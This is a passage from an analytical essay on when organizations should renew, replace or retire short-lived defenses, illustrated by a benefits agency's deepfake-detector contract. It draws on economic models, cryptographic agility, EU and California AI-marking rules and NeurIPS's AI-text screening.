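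The reactive defender can even do better than one who plans ahead without knowing what attackers want. Suppose the agency pays ten types of benefit, and only one is worth defrauding. If the agency can't tell which, it may spread its budget evenly and spend a tenth on that type. The attacker's return would then be ten times what it would be if the agency had spent the whole budget there. An agency that responded to attacks would soon learn where to concentrate its spending.

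The proof requires that the defender can survive any single attack and can move its budget without penalty. Renewable contracts help meet the second requirement, because the agency can put uncommitted money into whichever defense needs it. An agency that has spent its budget on buying a detector outright can't do this, even if attacks clearly reveal a new weakness.

The guarantee may take a long time to become useful, though. Each round is a chance to move money, so an agency that revises its budget monthly would need more than eight years to complete 100 rounds. The limit describes the worst case, and the agency might learn faster in practice. Still, a public body with an annual budget will gain much less from reacting than a security team that can reassign staff every week.

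The fixed plan is also a weak standard when threats change quickly. Barth and colleagues say their results are similar if the rival plan can change a fixed number of times. But their model still assumes that money spent on a route keeps its effect, and a new generator can make earlier spending on a detector worthless. An agency that reacts to attacks could therefore match the best fixed plan and still be badly protected.

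### Where learning from attacks fails

Both models assume that the defender survives each attack and gets another chance. An attack in Böhme and Moore's example costs 2.5% of the asset's value. Barth and colleagues say reactive defense is unsuitable for catastrophic attacks, because the defender may not get another round in which to use what it learned.

In DNA-order screening, a single missed order could help someone make a pandemic pathogen. Suppliers can still renew their screening in small steps if they use tests like The Paraphrase Project's, rather than actual attacks, to decide what to fix.

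To learn from attacks, a defender also has to detect them. In Barth and colleagues' model, the defender learns the attacker's path after every round, but the benefits agency may not discover a successful deepfake for months. If it counts only the attacks it catches, it may put more money into defenses that already work and neglect those that are failing. Auditing a random sample of approved claims would help correct this bias.

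Waiting to see which gaps attackers exploit can also harm people other than the defender. Böhme and Moore warn that their model includes the defender's own losses but leaves out the harm that insecurity does to the public. For example, an agency that leaves a gap open to see whether fraudsters use it puts at risk the people whose identities they would steal.

### When one large purchase is better

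Kort, Murto and Pawlina (2010), in *Uncertainty and stepwise investment*, found that uncertainty favors investing all at once over investing in steps, contrary to what one might expect. In their model, a company can complete a project all at once or in two stages, and it chooses when to make each investment. The staged version costs more in total but lets the company do the more profitable part sooner. The more uncertain future revenue is, the smaller the premium the company should pay to invest in stages.

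Kort and colleagues explain that greater uncertainty makes a company more reluctant to pay for any change it can't reverse. Investing in two stages requires two such changes, while waiting and investing once requires only one. Slow growth and high interest rates favor investing in stages, because both make it more costly to postpone the profitable part until the whole project is worthwhile.

Suppose the first stage accounts for a share a of the cost and a share g of the benefit. The staged version is worth choosing if its total cost, as a multiple of the one-stage cost, is below

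[g(g/a)^(b−1) + (1 − g)((1 − g)/(1 − a))^(b−1)]^(1/(b−1)).

The exponent b is the one from the build-or-wait formula, and it falls as uncertainty rises. For example, the agency might first cover the types of claim with the most fraud, paying half the cost for 70% of the benefit. The table shows the most it should pay for stages, per $100 of the one-stage price:

| Chance to build | 20% volatility | 40% volatility |
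|---|---|---|
| Survives | $17 extra | $13 extra |
| Can expire when a new generator appears | $30 extra | $22 extra |

Uncertainty about future fraud lowers the figures in both rows, as Kort and colleagues found, but obsolescence raises them. The risk that a new generator will end the chance to build the defense acts like a higher interest rate, so postponing the most useful part loses more value. Building a short-lived defense in stages can therefore be worthwhile even when future fraud is very uncertain.

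The result also depends on being able to postpone the large purchase. The agency might not be able to if, for example, a grant must be spent before the end of the year. If its only choices are to buy everything today or to buy part today and decide about the rest later, more uncertainty favors the partial purchase. *Stepwise investment and capacity sizing under uncertainty* (2016) confirmed the original result for projects of fixed size, but found that building in stages was always better when the company could also choose how much to build.

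Kort and colleagues left learning and operating costs out of their model, and acknowledged that investing in stages lets an organization build competence gradually. Their stages also add permanent capacity, whereas a renewable commitment lapses unless the agency pays again. The model is therefore more useful for deciding whether the agency should cover its types of claim one by one than for choosing between a three-month and a two-year contract.

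Many small payments can also add up to a large one. Siddiqui (2012), in *Valuing Managerial Flexibility in Technology R&D*, modeled a company that launches a product and then pays for each improved version as it arrives. If the company has to adopt every upgrade, it should count the present value of all those future payments when it decides whether to start. A $50,000 update every 2.2 months costs about $268,000 a year, or $2.7 million in present value if the updates continue forever and the discount rate is 10%. The agency avoids committing to that whole cost only if it is actually able to stop buying updates.

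### When the next technology is close

Ye and colleagues studied companies that could invest in an existing clean-energy technology or wait for a better one. A company that invests gets better at using the technology it has, but can't switch to the next one. Companies should invest earlier when they learn quickly from production and the next technology is far off, and wait when a breakthrough is near.

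According to the study's abstract, early investment should also be smaller, but the proofs and summary table show that it should be larger. In the model, a company that produces more learns faster, so strong learning is a reason to start early and on a large scale. The same reasoning favors a short trial of the detector on all claims over a long trial on a few.

Ye and colleagues use the model to explain why US companies invested heavily in wind and solar power but little in ethanol from grasses and crop waste. Producers of this ethanol could also expect to learn a lot from experience, but two new refining methods seemed likely to arrive within three to five years and cut operating costs by 35% to 65%. US output of this ethanol was below 4 million gallons in 2015, compared with an original target of 3 billion.

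Improvements that existing users can adopt have a different effect. In the model, small improvements encourage companies to invest early, because they can still adopt them afterward. Large or frequent improvements encourage waiting, because producing with the unimproved version in the meantime costs too much. A detector subscription with regular retraining provides small improvements. A general-purpose model that could replace the detector entirely would be more like a new refining method, so the agency should be wary of a long contract if it expects such a model soon.

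The model allows only one investment, so it overstates the danger of choosing too early for an agency that can switch products every quarter. Such an agency risks the cost of switching and whatever remains on its current contract.

### Holding a defense in reserve

A defense can become less effective with use, because fraudsters learn how to evade it. An organization might therefore save its best detector for when it matters most. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) analyzes the same choice from an attacker's side, where a government must decide when to use a secret way into an adversary's computers, given that using it may lead the adversary to close it.

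The answer depends on two probabilities. Stealth, S, is the chance that the resource will still work next year if its owner uses it now. Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work if the owner doesn't. The owner knows what is at stake today and how often higher stakes occur, and uses the resource only when the stakes reach a chosen threshold. If q is the chance of that in a given year, G is the average gain when it happens, and w is the value today of a dollar next year, the resource is worth

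V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)].

Suppose a die roll sets each year's stakes, from 1 to 6, and the discount factor w is 0.9. Let P be the chance that an unused resource still works the next year, and S the chance that a used one does. If P is 0.1 and S is 0.05, the owner should use the resource every year, because it will probably be useless soon anyway. If P is 1 and S is 0.5, the owner should wait for a roll of 4 or higher. Waiting makes sense when using the resource exposes it, an unused resource stays useful, and high stakes are rare.

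Software vulnerabilities can remain usable for years. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that, over three years, other researchers independently found only about 3% to 5% of the vulnerabilities discovered in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Detectors become obsolete faster because new generators arrive whether or not anyone uses the detector. At a continuous obsolescence rate of 50% a year, the probability that an unused detector still works after a year (P) is about 0.61. If use doubles that rate, the probability for a detector in use (S) is about 0.37.

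Holding back such a detector gains little, even when the stakes vary greatly. If each year's stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, the best policy is to use the detector only when they are 4 or more, but this is worth only about 7% more than using it every year. The agency faces a steady stream of similar frauds, and when stakes are constant, Axelrod and Iliev advise using the resource as soon and for as long as possible.

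Holding a method back makes more sense when it would work for years if kept secret but fail quickly once known. An election authority with a private way to recognize fakes from one widely used generator might save it for a video that could change a result. Even then, people may keep adopting other generators while the authority waits.

The owner can also use a defense in ways that reveal less about it. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, relied on four undisclosed software flaws that its makers could not expect to stay usable. They used it promptly but designed it to hide its effects, and it escaped detection for 17 months. The benefits agency could similarly deploy its detector at once and send flagged claims to a general review, without telling applicants which check they failed. Honest claimants would still need a way to have a person reconsider the decision.

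### Conditions that favor each choice

| Condition | Choice it favors | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A much better or cheaper defense is due soon | Waiting | High losses in the meantime, or a contract that makes switching cheap |
| A fresh defense prevents less than √(2Fk) of harm a month | Waiting until updates cost less or harm grows | Sharing the cost of updates with other organizations |
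| Use would expose a method that otherwise keeps well, and high stakes are rare | Waiting, with the method in reserve | New generators that would make the method useless anyway |
| Updates are cheap and the defense declines steadily | Renewing on a schedule | Price increases or faster decline |
| Failures are sudden but cheap tests can reveal them | Renewing, with updates only after a failed test | Slow repairs |
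| Attacks are survivable and visible, and money can move freely | Renewing, with spending guided by attacks | Heavy losses for people outside the organization |
| One missed attack could be catastrophic | Building protection before any attack, then renewing it after tests | A broader defense that limits the damage |
| Steps cost much more than a single purchase, and the defense is likely to last | One large commitment | A high obsolescence rate |
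| Wide use teaches much more than a small trial, and the next technology is far off | One large, early commitment | A short contract that covers every case |
| Part of the project will work with any later defense | One large commitment to that part, with renewals for the rest | A change in the route that attackers use |

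## Writing, monitoring and ending a renewable commitment

The benefits agency can replace a failed detector cheaply only if it has kept the detector separate from its other systems. The vendor contract should state the detector version in use, the accuracy the vendor must achieve and the contract's expiry date. The agency should also decide in advance which results will lead it to renew, replace or retire the detector.

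### Dividing the defense into lasting and perishable parts

The agency can reasonably make a long commitment to any part of the defense that would still be useful if the next detector came from another vendor and looked for a different kind of fake.

| Commit for years | Commit for months |
|---|---|
| The authority to check every claim before payment | The detector's model weights |
| A connection to the claims system that accepts any vendor's detector | The threshold for flagging a video |
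| A dated collection of genuine and fake videos that the agency owns | Rules for spotting one kind of fake |
| Staff who can investigate a suspicious claim | Training on one vendor's alerts |

The lasting parts still need upkeep. Genuine videos change as claimants buy new phones, so the agency should add recent ones to the collection every quarter. It should also own the collection, because a vendor that holds the only labeled examples is hard to leave.

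Suppose $200,000 of the agency's $600,000 outlay goes to the connection, the video collection and general staff training, and these last eight years on average instead of two. With a 10% discount rate, financing and replacing them costs (0.10 + 0.125) × $200,000, or $45,000 a year. The other $400,000 goes to the detector, which still lasts two years on average and so costs (0.10 + 0.50) × $400,000, or $240,000 a year. The total is $285,000 a year, compared with $360,000 if the agency has to replace everything whenever the detector fails. The agency would therefore break even if it paid about $333,000 extra upfront for lasting parts that work with any detector.

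### Cryptographic agility

Security engineers already design some systems so that one cryptographic algorithm can replace another, a practice called cryptographic agility. Without it, programmers may write the name and key length of a single algorithm into hundreds of programs. In an agile system, those programs call one shared signing service, and each signed record has a label naming the algorithm used to sign it.

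To replace an algorithm, engineers add the new one to the service, use it for new records, and re-sign the old records that still matter. They then remove the old algorithm from the system's list of accepted algorithms. If they skip this step, an attacker may be able to make the system fall back on the weak algorithm.

The interface has to leave room for replacements that are quite different from the original. A common type of elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, while the smallest signature in ML-DSA, one of NIST's newer standards, takes 2,420. A database with a 64-byte field for signatures would need rebuilding even if the software could switch algorithms.

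Cryptographic algorithms often stay in use for decades, so an organization could reasonably have listed them among its lasting parts. But on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of their unreleased models had revealed flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Each company made its discovery independently. The flaws are mathematical, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public, and NIST's post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected.

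Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to those standards several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), three days before the announcement, eight large technology companies backed US government guidance to speed up the same move.

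The December 5 statement does not name the affected algorithms, so most organizations cannot tell which of their systems depend on them. Organizations with agile systems can switch anyway, but others first have to find every place where their programs use the old algorithms.

Replacements can have weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world is still choosing new ones. A flaw is much easier to fix if someone finds it before organizations adopt the algorithm.

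The agency should therefore treat "lasting" as a forecast and give each lasting part a review date. For example, the digital driver's licenses that Login.gov accepts depend on cryptographic signatures. Before relying on these licenses, the agency should ask how the issuing states would replace the signature algorithm and how long that would take.

Agility does not reverse earlier exposure or losses, though. Changing an encryption algorithm does not protect encrypted data that someone has already copied, and a new deepfake detector does not recover payments that the old one let through.

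### Terms for the contract

The most important term is a minimum detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. Jabarian and Imas call the limit on false positives a policy cap. The contract should also specify the test material. Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?* reports that the commercial text detectors in Jabarian and Imas's study were less accurate on passages under 50 words, and a video detector may similarly do worse on short or compressed clips.

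Vendors do not always publish both error rates together. Emily (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, objected that one of Pangram's case studies reports only missed AI texts (2 out of 1,000 from Gemini 3.8 Flash), while another reports only false flags (none in 25,996 student essays). A detector could get a perfect score on the first test by calling everything AI-written, and on the second by calling everything human.

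Emily is also suspicious of the zero false flags, since perfect results often come from a flawed test. But a detector that wrongly flagged one essay in 10,000 would have about a 7% chance of flagging none of the 25,996, so the result is compatible with a low but nonzero error rate. Both case studies used Pangram 4, so they are more informative together than separately. The agency should still require a single test that measures both rates on material like its own.

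A quick check after each major model release is practical. On March 6, 2026, the day after GPT-5.4 came out, Pangram published a post about whether its detector worked on the new model. But the vendor's result was far better than what Ren and colleagues found on scientific abstracts, so the agency should also run its own test.

The contract also has to allow for updates, because a detector that never changes will become outdated. But if the vendor can change the detector without notice, the agency's last test may no longer apply. The agency can name a version in the contract, receive every update, and switch only after the new version passes its test.

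| Term | Possible wording for the agency |
|---|---|
| Version | The contract names the version and threshold, and the vendor gives 60 days' notice before retiring that version |
| Updates | The fee covers all updates, and the agency tests each one before using it |
| Accuracy | The detector catches at least 66% of deepfakes while flagging at most 1% of genuine videos |
| Retest | The agency tests the detector within 14 days of each major generator's release |
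| Repair | After a failed retest, the vendor has 60 days to supply a version that passes, or the agency can leave |
| Expiry | The contract ends after three months unless a named official renews it with the latest test results attached |
| Exit | The agency keeps its videos, scores and decision records in a format that other products can read |

### Triggers for renewing, replacing and retiring

The 66% in the table comes from the agency's costs. Each deepfake it catches saves $1,300, counting the harm to the victim of identity theft. Running the detector costs $50,000 a month, and the false flags cost honest claimants about $9,900. If the subscription costs $25,000 a month and the detector catches c deepfakes, then

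monthly net benefit = $1,300c − $59,900 − $25,000.

This is positive only if the detector catches at least 66 deepfakes a month, or 66% of the 100 that arrive. Once the agency has paid for the quarter, however, the fee is a sunk cost. For the rest of that quarter, the detector is worth running if it catches at least 47. (These figures include harm to the public, while the 50-deepfake floor used earlier counted only the agency's own savings.)

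| What the agency finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| 66 or more deepfakes caught a month | Renews |
| 47 to 65 caught | Uses the detector until the quarter ends, then replaces it or negotiates a lower fee |
| 46 or fewer caught | Turns the detector off now |
| Fewer than 66% of a new generator's fakes caught | Gives the vendor 60 days to fix it |
| More than 1% of genuine videos flagged | Raises the threshold at once and measures the detection rate again |
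| A rival product would repay the cost of switching | Replaces the detector at the next renewal |

For example, at 58 catches a month, the agency should pay no more than $15,500 a month for the next quarter. If a rival would catch eight more deepfakes a month for the same fee, the agency would save an extra $10,400 a month by switching and recover a $60,000 switching cost in about six months.

The agency does not have to turn the detector off as soon as it fails a retest. The detector in the earlier example catches 95% of fakes from older generators but only 4% from a new one. If the new generator makes a share s of all fakes, the overall detection rate is 95 − 91s percent. The rate falls below the renewal level when s reaches about 33%, and below the level for turning the detector off at about 54%. If the share rises from zero by five percentage points a month, it will be 10% when the vendor's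 60 days end, and the detector will still catch about 86% of fakes overall.

A test result near a trigger can fall on the wrong side of it by chance. If a detector's true rate is 66%, a test with 100 fakes will usually give a result between 57% and 75%. The agency could treat any result in that range as inconclusive and test another 300 fakes, which would narrow the margin of error to about five points either way.

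### Rules that fix a technique and rules that require a result

Regulators face the same choice as the agency, but they have to write one rule for many organizations. A rule that requires a specific technique is easy to follow and inspect, but organizations can comply with it after the technique has stopped working. Requiring a level of performance instead lets them change techniques, but only works if someone has a good test of that performance.

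The EU combines a general legal requirement with a code that names specific techniques. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires companies whose AI systems generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognize it as AI-generated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. For most media, companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) must use both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique yet meets all four requirements. A company may later switch to another method, even a single technique, if it can prove to the authorities that it works at least as well.

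There are no recognized benchmarks for such a comparison yet, so companies can rely on their own documented tests, which the authorities may review. The flexibility is therefore less useful than it appears, because each company can design the test it has to pass.

Under the code, detectors that look for traces of generation, like the agency's, are optional because the drafters judged them too immature to meet the Act's requirements. This was sensible, since many such detectors have become much less reliable as generators changed, and a legal duty to use one would have kept companies paying for it after it failed.

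Its rule for retiring a detection tool is a good model for contracts too. A company must replace the tool with one that works at least as well and can still detect content marked in the past. If the company stops offering its own tool without replacing it, for example because the company closes, it must give the tool to the authorities.

In July 2026, the European Commission and the AI Board found the code adequate for demonstrating compliance, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show that their own measures are adequate. The Commission notes that different national authorities will assess those measures case by case. This gives companies a reason to use the named techniques even though the code permits others.

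California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942, passed in 2024) applies to providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. They must offer a free tool that checks whether their own system made or altered an image, video or audio recording, and put hidden disclosures in the system's output. The Act does not cover text. It sets no minimum detection rate, but providers must collect feedback on how well the tool works and use it in any attempt to improve the tool. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the start date from January to August 2026.

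| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | The EU's marking rule takes effect for new AI systems, along with its duty to label deepfakes and some published text; California's Act takes effect |
| December 2, 2026 | The EU's marking rule extends to systems already on the market before August 2 |
| January 1, 2027 | California's rules extend to large online platforms |
| February 2, 2027 | Deadline in the EU for providers to make watermark detection work across systems |

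The European Commission will review the code at least every two years. That is slow compared with commercial detectors, whose versions may last only a few months. But a watermark is a signal that the provider adds on purpose, so the provider can keep using it after releasing a new model.

The agency still needs a detector under both laws. Fraudsters can use a generator that adds no marks, or strip the marks out, so an unmarked video may still be fake. Checking for marks takes little extra work, and a valid mark is good evidence that AI made or altered the video.

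### Verdicts on people

An organization that uses a detector to accuse people needs stronger safeguards than one that uses it to choose which claims to investigate, as NeurIPS's 2026 screening of position papers shows. Authors had to write their position papers substantially themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. NeurIPS (2026) ran the detector Pangram 3.3.2 on 969 submissions, rejected 178 without review, and asked authors for evidence that another 123 had followed the rule.

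Pangram splits a paper into passages and reports the percentage that it classifies as AI-generated. With its usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 28.2% of the submissions scored 100%. The chairs worried that a little AI text might make Pangram flag a whole passage, so they switched to passages of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% then fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

| Score | Other condition | Outcome | Papers |
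|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | Rejected | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had several solo papers, at least one of them above 80%, or another rejected paper | Rejected | 79 |
| At least 50% | The authors declared no AI use, or made no declaration | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Asked for evidence | 123 |

There is a good case for the chairs' decision. They had announced the rule in advance, and AI-written papers shift the work of checking from authors to reviewers. As a control, the chairs ran the detector on 159 papers from a 2022 conference held before ChatGPT came out, and all scored below 50%. The same version of the detector later flagged only one of Nakajima and Mizuno's 5,000 human-written abstracts.

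The chairs' own tests of permitted AI use were much weaker. They had GPT-5.5 edit 100-word passages from ten papers in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits, but with ten samples, the true false-flag rate for any one kind of edit could be as high as 26%. The chairs also allowed no ordinary appeals for the 178 rejected papers, even though 22 of them could have scored as low as 50%.

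In *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, Jessica (2026) used a simple model to examine when a detector's flag alone justifies rejecting a paper. Suppose 40% of authors write their own papers, 40% let AI do much of the thinking and writing, and 20% have their own ideas but let AI write them up. If the detector flags nearly all AI writing and almost no human writing, the chance that a flagged paper's ideas came largely from AI is 40/(40 + 20), or about 67%.

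If rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as letting an unacceptable one through, rejection makes sense only when the chance that a flagged paper is unacceptable is above 67%. In the example, the chance is exactly at that threshold. If 25% of authors had their own ideas but used AI to write them up, and 35% wrote their own papers, the chance would fall to 62%, and the flag would not be enough to justify rejection. Jessica stressed that the shares were guesses, but still thought the flood of poor AI-written papers threatened science more than discouraging AI writing would.

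The disagreement is mostly about the purpose of the rule. NeurIPS prohibited extensive AI writing regardless of who had the ideas, so authors in both AI-writing groups broke the rule. With Jessica's figures, more than 99.9% of flags would therefore be correct. Someone who thinks only the ideas matter would object to those rejections even if the detector never made a mistake.

Pangram 3.3.2 was weeks old when the chairs used it, so obsolescence does not explain any errors they made. But by September, in Nakajima and Mizuno's test, it missed most of the rewrites by the new Muse-Glimmer and few of those by GPT-5. If a conference had used it then, whether authors were punished would have depended as much on which model they used as on whether they broke the rule. An author who contested a verdict after Pangram retired the version might also have been unable to get the paper rechecked with it.

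An outdated detector can also make accusations much less reliable when few people break the rule. Suppose 5% of authors break it. If a new detector catches all of them and wrongly flags one honest author in 10,000, about 99.8% of its flags are correct. If it later catches only 20% of rule-breakers, and changes in human writing raise its false positive rate to 1%, only about 51% of its flags are correct.

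The NeurIPS appeal process depends less on the detector's age. Authors eligible to appeal had to share a version history of their paper showing what they had written before using AI, what the AI changed, and how they checked the result. The chairs expect such records to become standard. An author could fake a version history, perhaps with an AI agent's help, but honest authors can use one to answer an accusation.

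Many people accused outside a formal process have no such opportunity. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter whose prospective client told her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample. McGraw said she wrote it all herself. An institution should at least tell the accused which version of a detector it used and when it last tested that version, and have a person consider their evidence before deciding.

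### Failures to watch for

A certificate can remain valid after its test is out of date, as could happen with DNA-screening software if NIST cannot afford new tests. A certificate should therefore list the detector version, the generators tested and the test date, and it should expire when a major new generator appears unless the detector passes a new test. EU enforcement could develop a similar weakness because the authorities will focus on whether companies that sign the code follow it. A company could therefore keep using the techniques named in the code after people have learned to remove the marks.

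Renewal can become a habit, especially if the staff who chose the detector also decide whether to keep it. The agency can give that decision to someone else and let the contract lapse if nobody presents a current test result. It should not accept automatic renewal, which makes continuing the default.

A detector may find few deepfakes in a year because fraudsters have given up, moved to another route, or found a way past it. Before managers cut the budget in response, the agency can distinguish these cases by thoroughly checking a random sample of approved claims, for example by contacting the claimants in person.

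Suppose the agency checks a sample of 300 approved claims a month. If 100 deepfakes arrive and the detector catches none, the agency has about an 80% chance of finding two or more in the sample. If the detector catches 90, the chance is about 4%. Two or more deepfakes in one month's sample are therefore a good reason to retest the detector immediately. If the sample continues to contain no deepfakes and the detector still catches the agency's test fakes, fraud through this route has probably fallen. The detector may have caused some of that decline, so the agency should keep sampling if it cuts the budget.

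Relying on one vendor exposes the agency to price increases, slow repairs and the vendor's closure. A working detector is worth about $57,000 a month to the agency and the public before subtracting the subscription fee. If the vendor closed and a replacement took six months, the agency and the public would lose about $343,000. With a 5% chance of closure each year, the agency could justify spending about $17,000 a year to keep a second product tested and ready to connect. The risk of price increases and slow repairs would justify spending more.

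### Retiring a detector

When the agency retires a detector, it should also review the claims it has handled since the detector last passed a test. If that was six weeks ago and the detector has caught nothing since, about 140 deepfakes may have led to payments. The agency can recheck the riskiest claims from that period and try to recover any money it wrongly paid. If the detector was flagging too many honest people, the agency should reopen the claims it delayed or refused and pay the people it owes.

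The agency should keep the scores, version number, threshold and test results for as long as claimants can appeal. It should also keep the video collection, the connection and the trained staff if it expects to need another detector, because rebuilding them could take months. It can then let the vendor's license expire and spend the money on defending whichever route fraudsters are using now.
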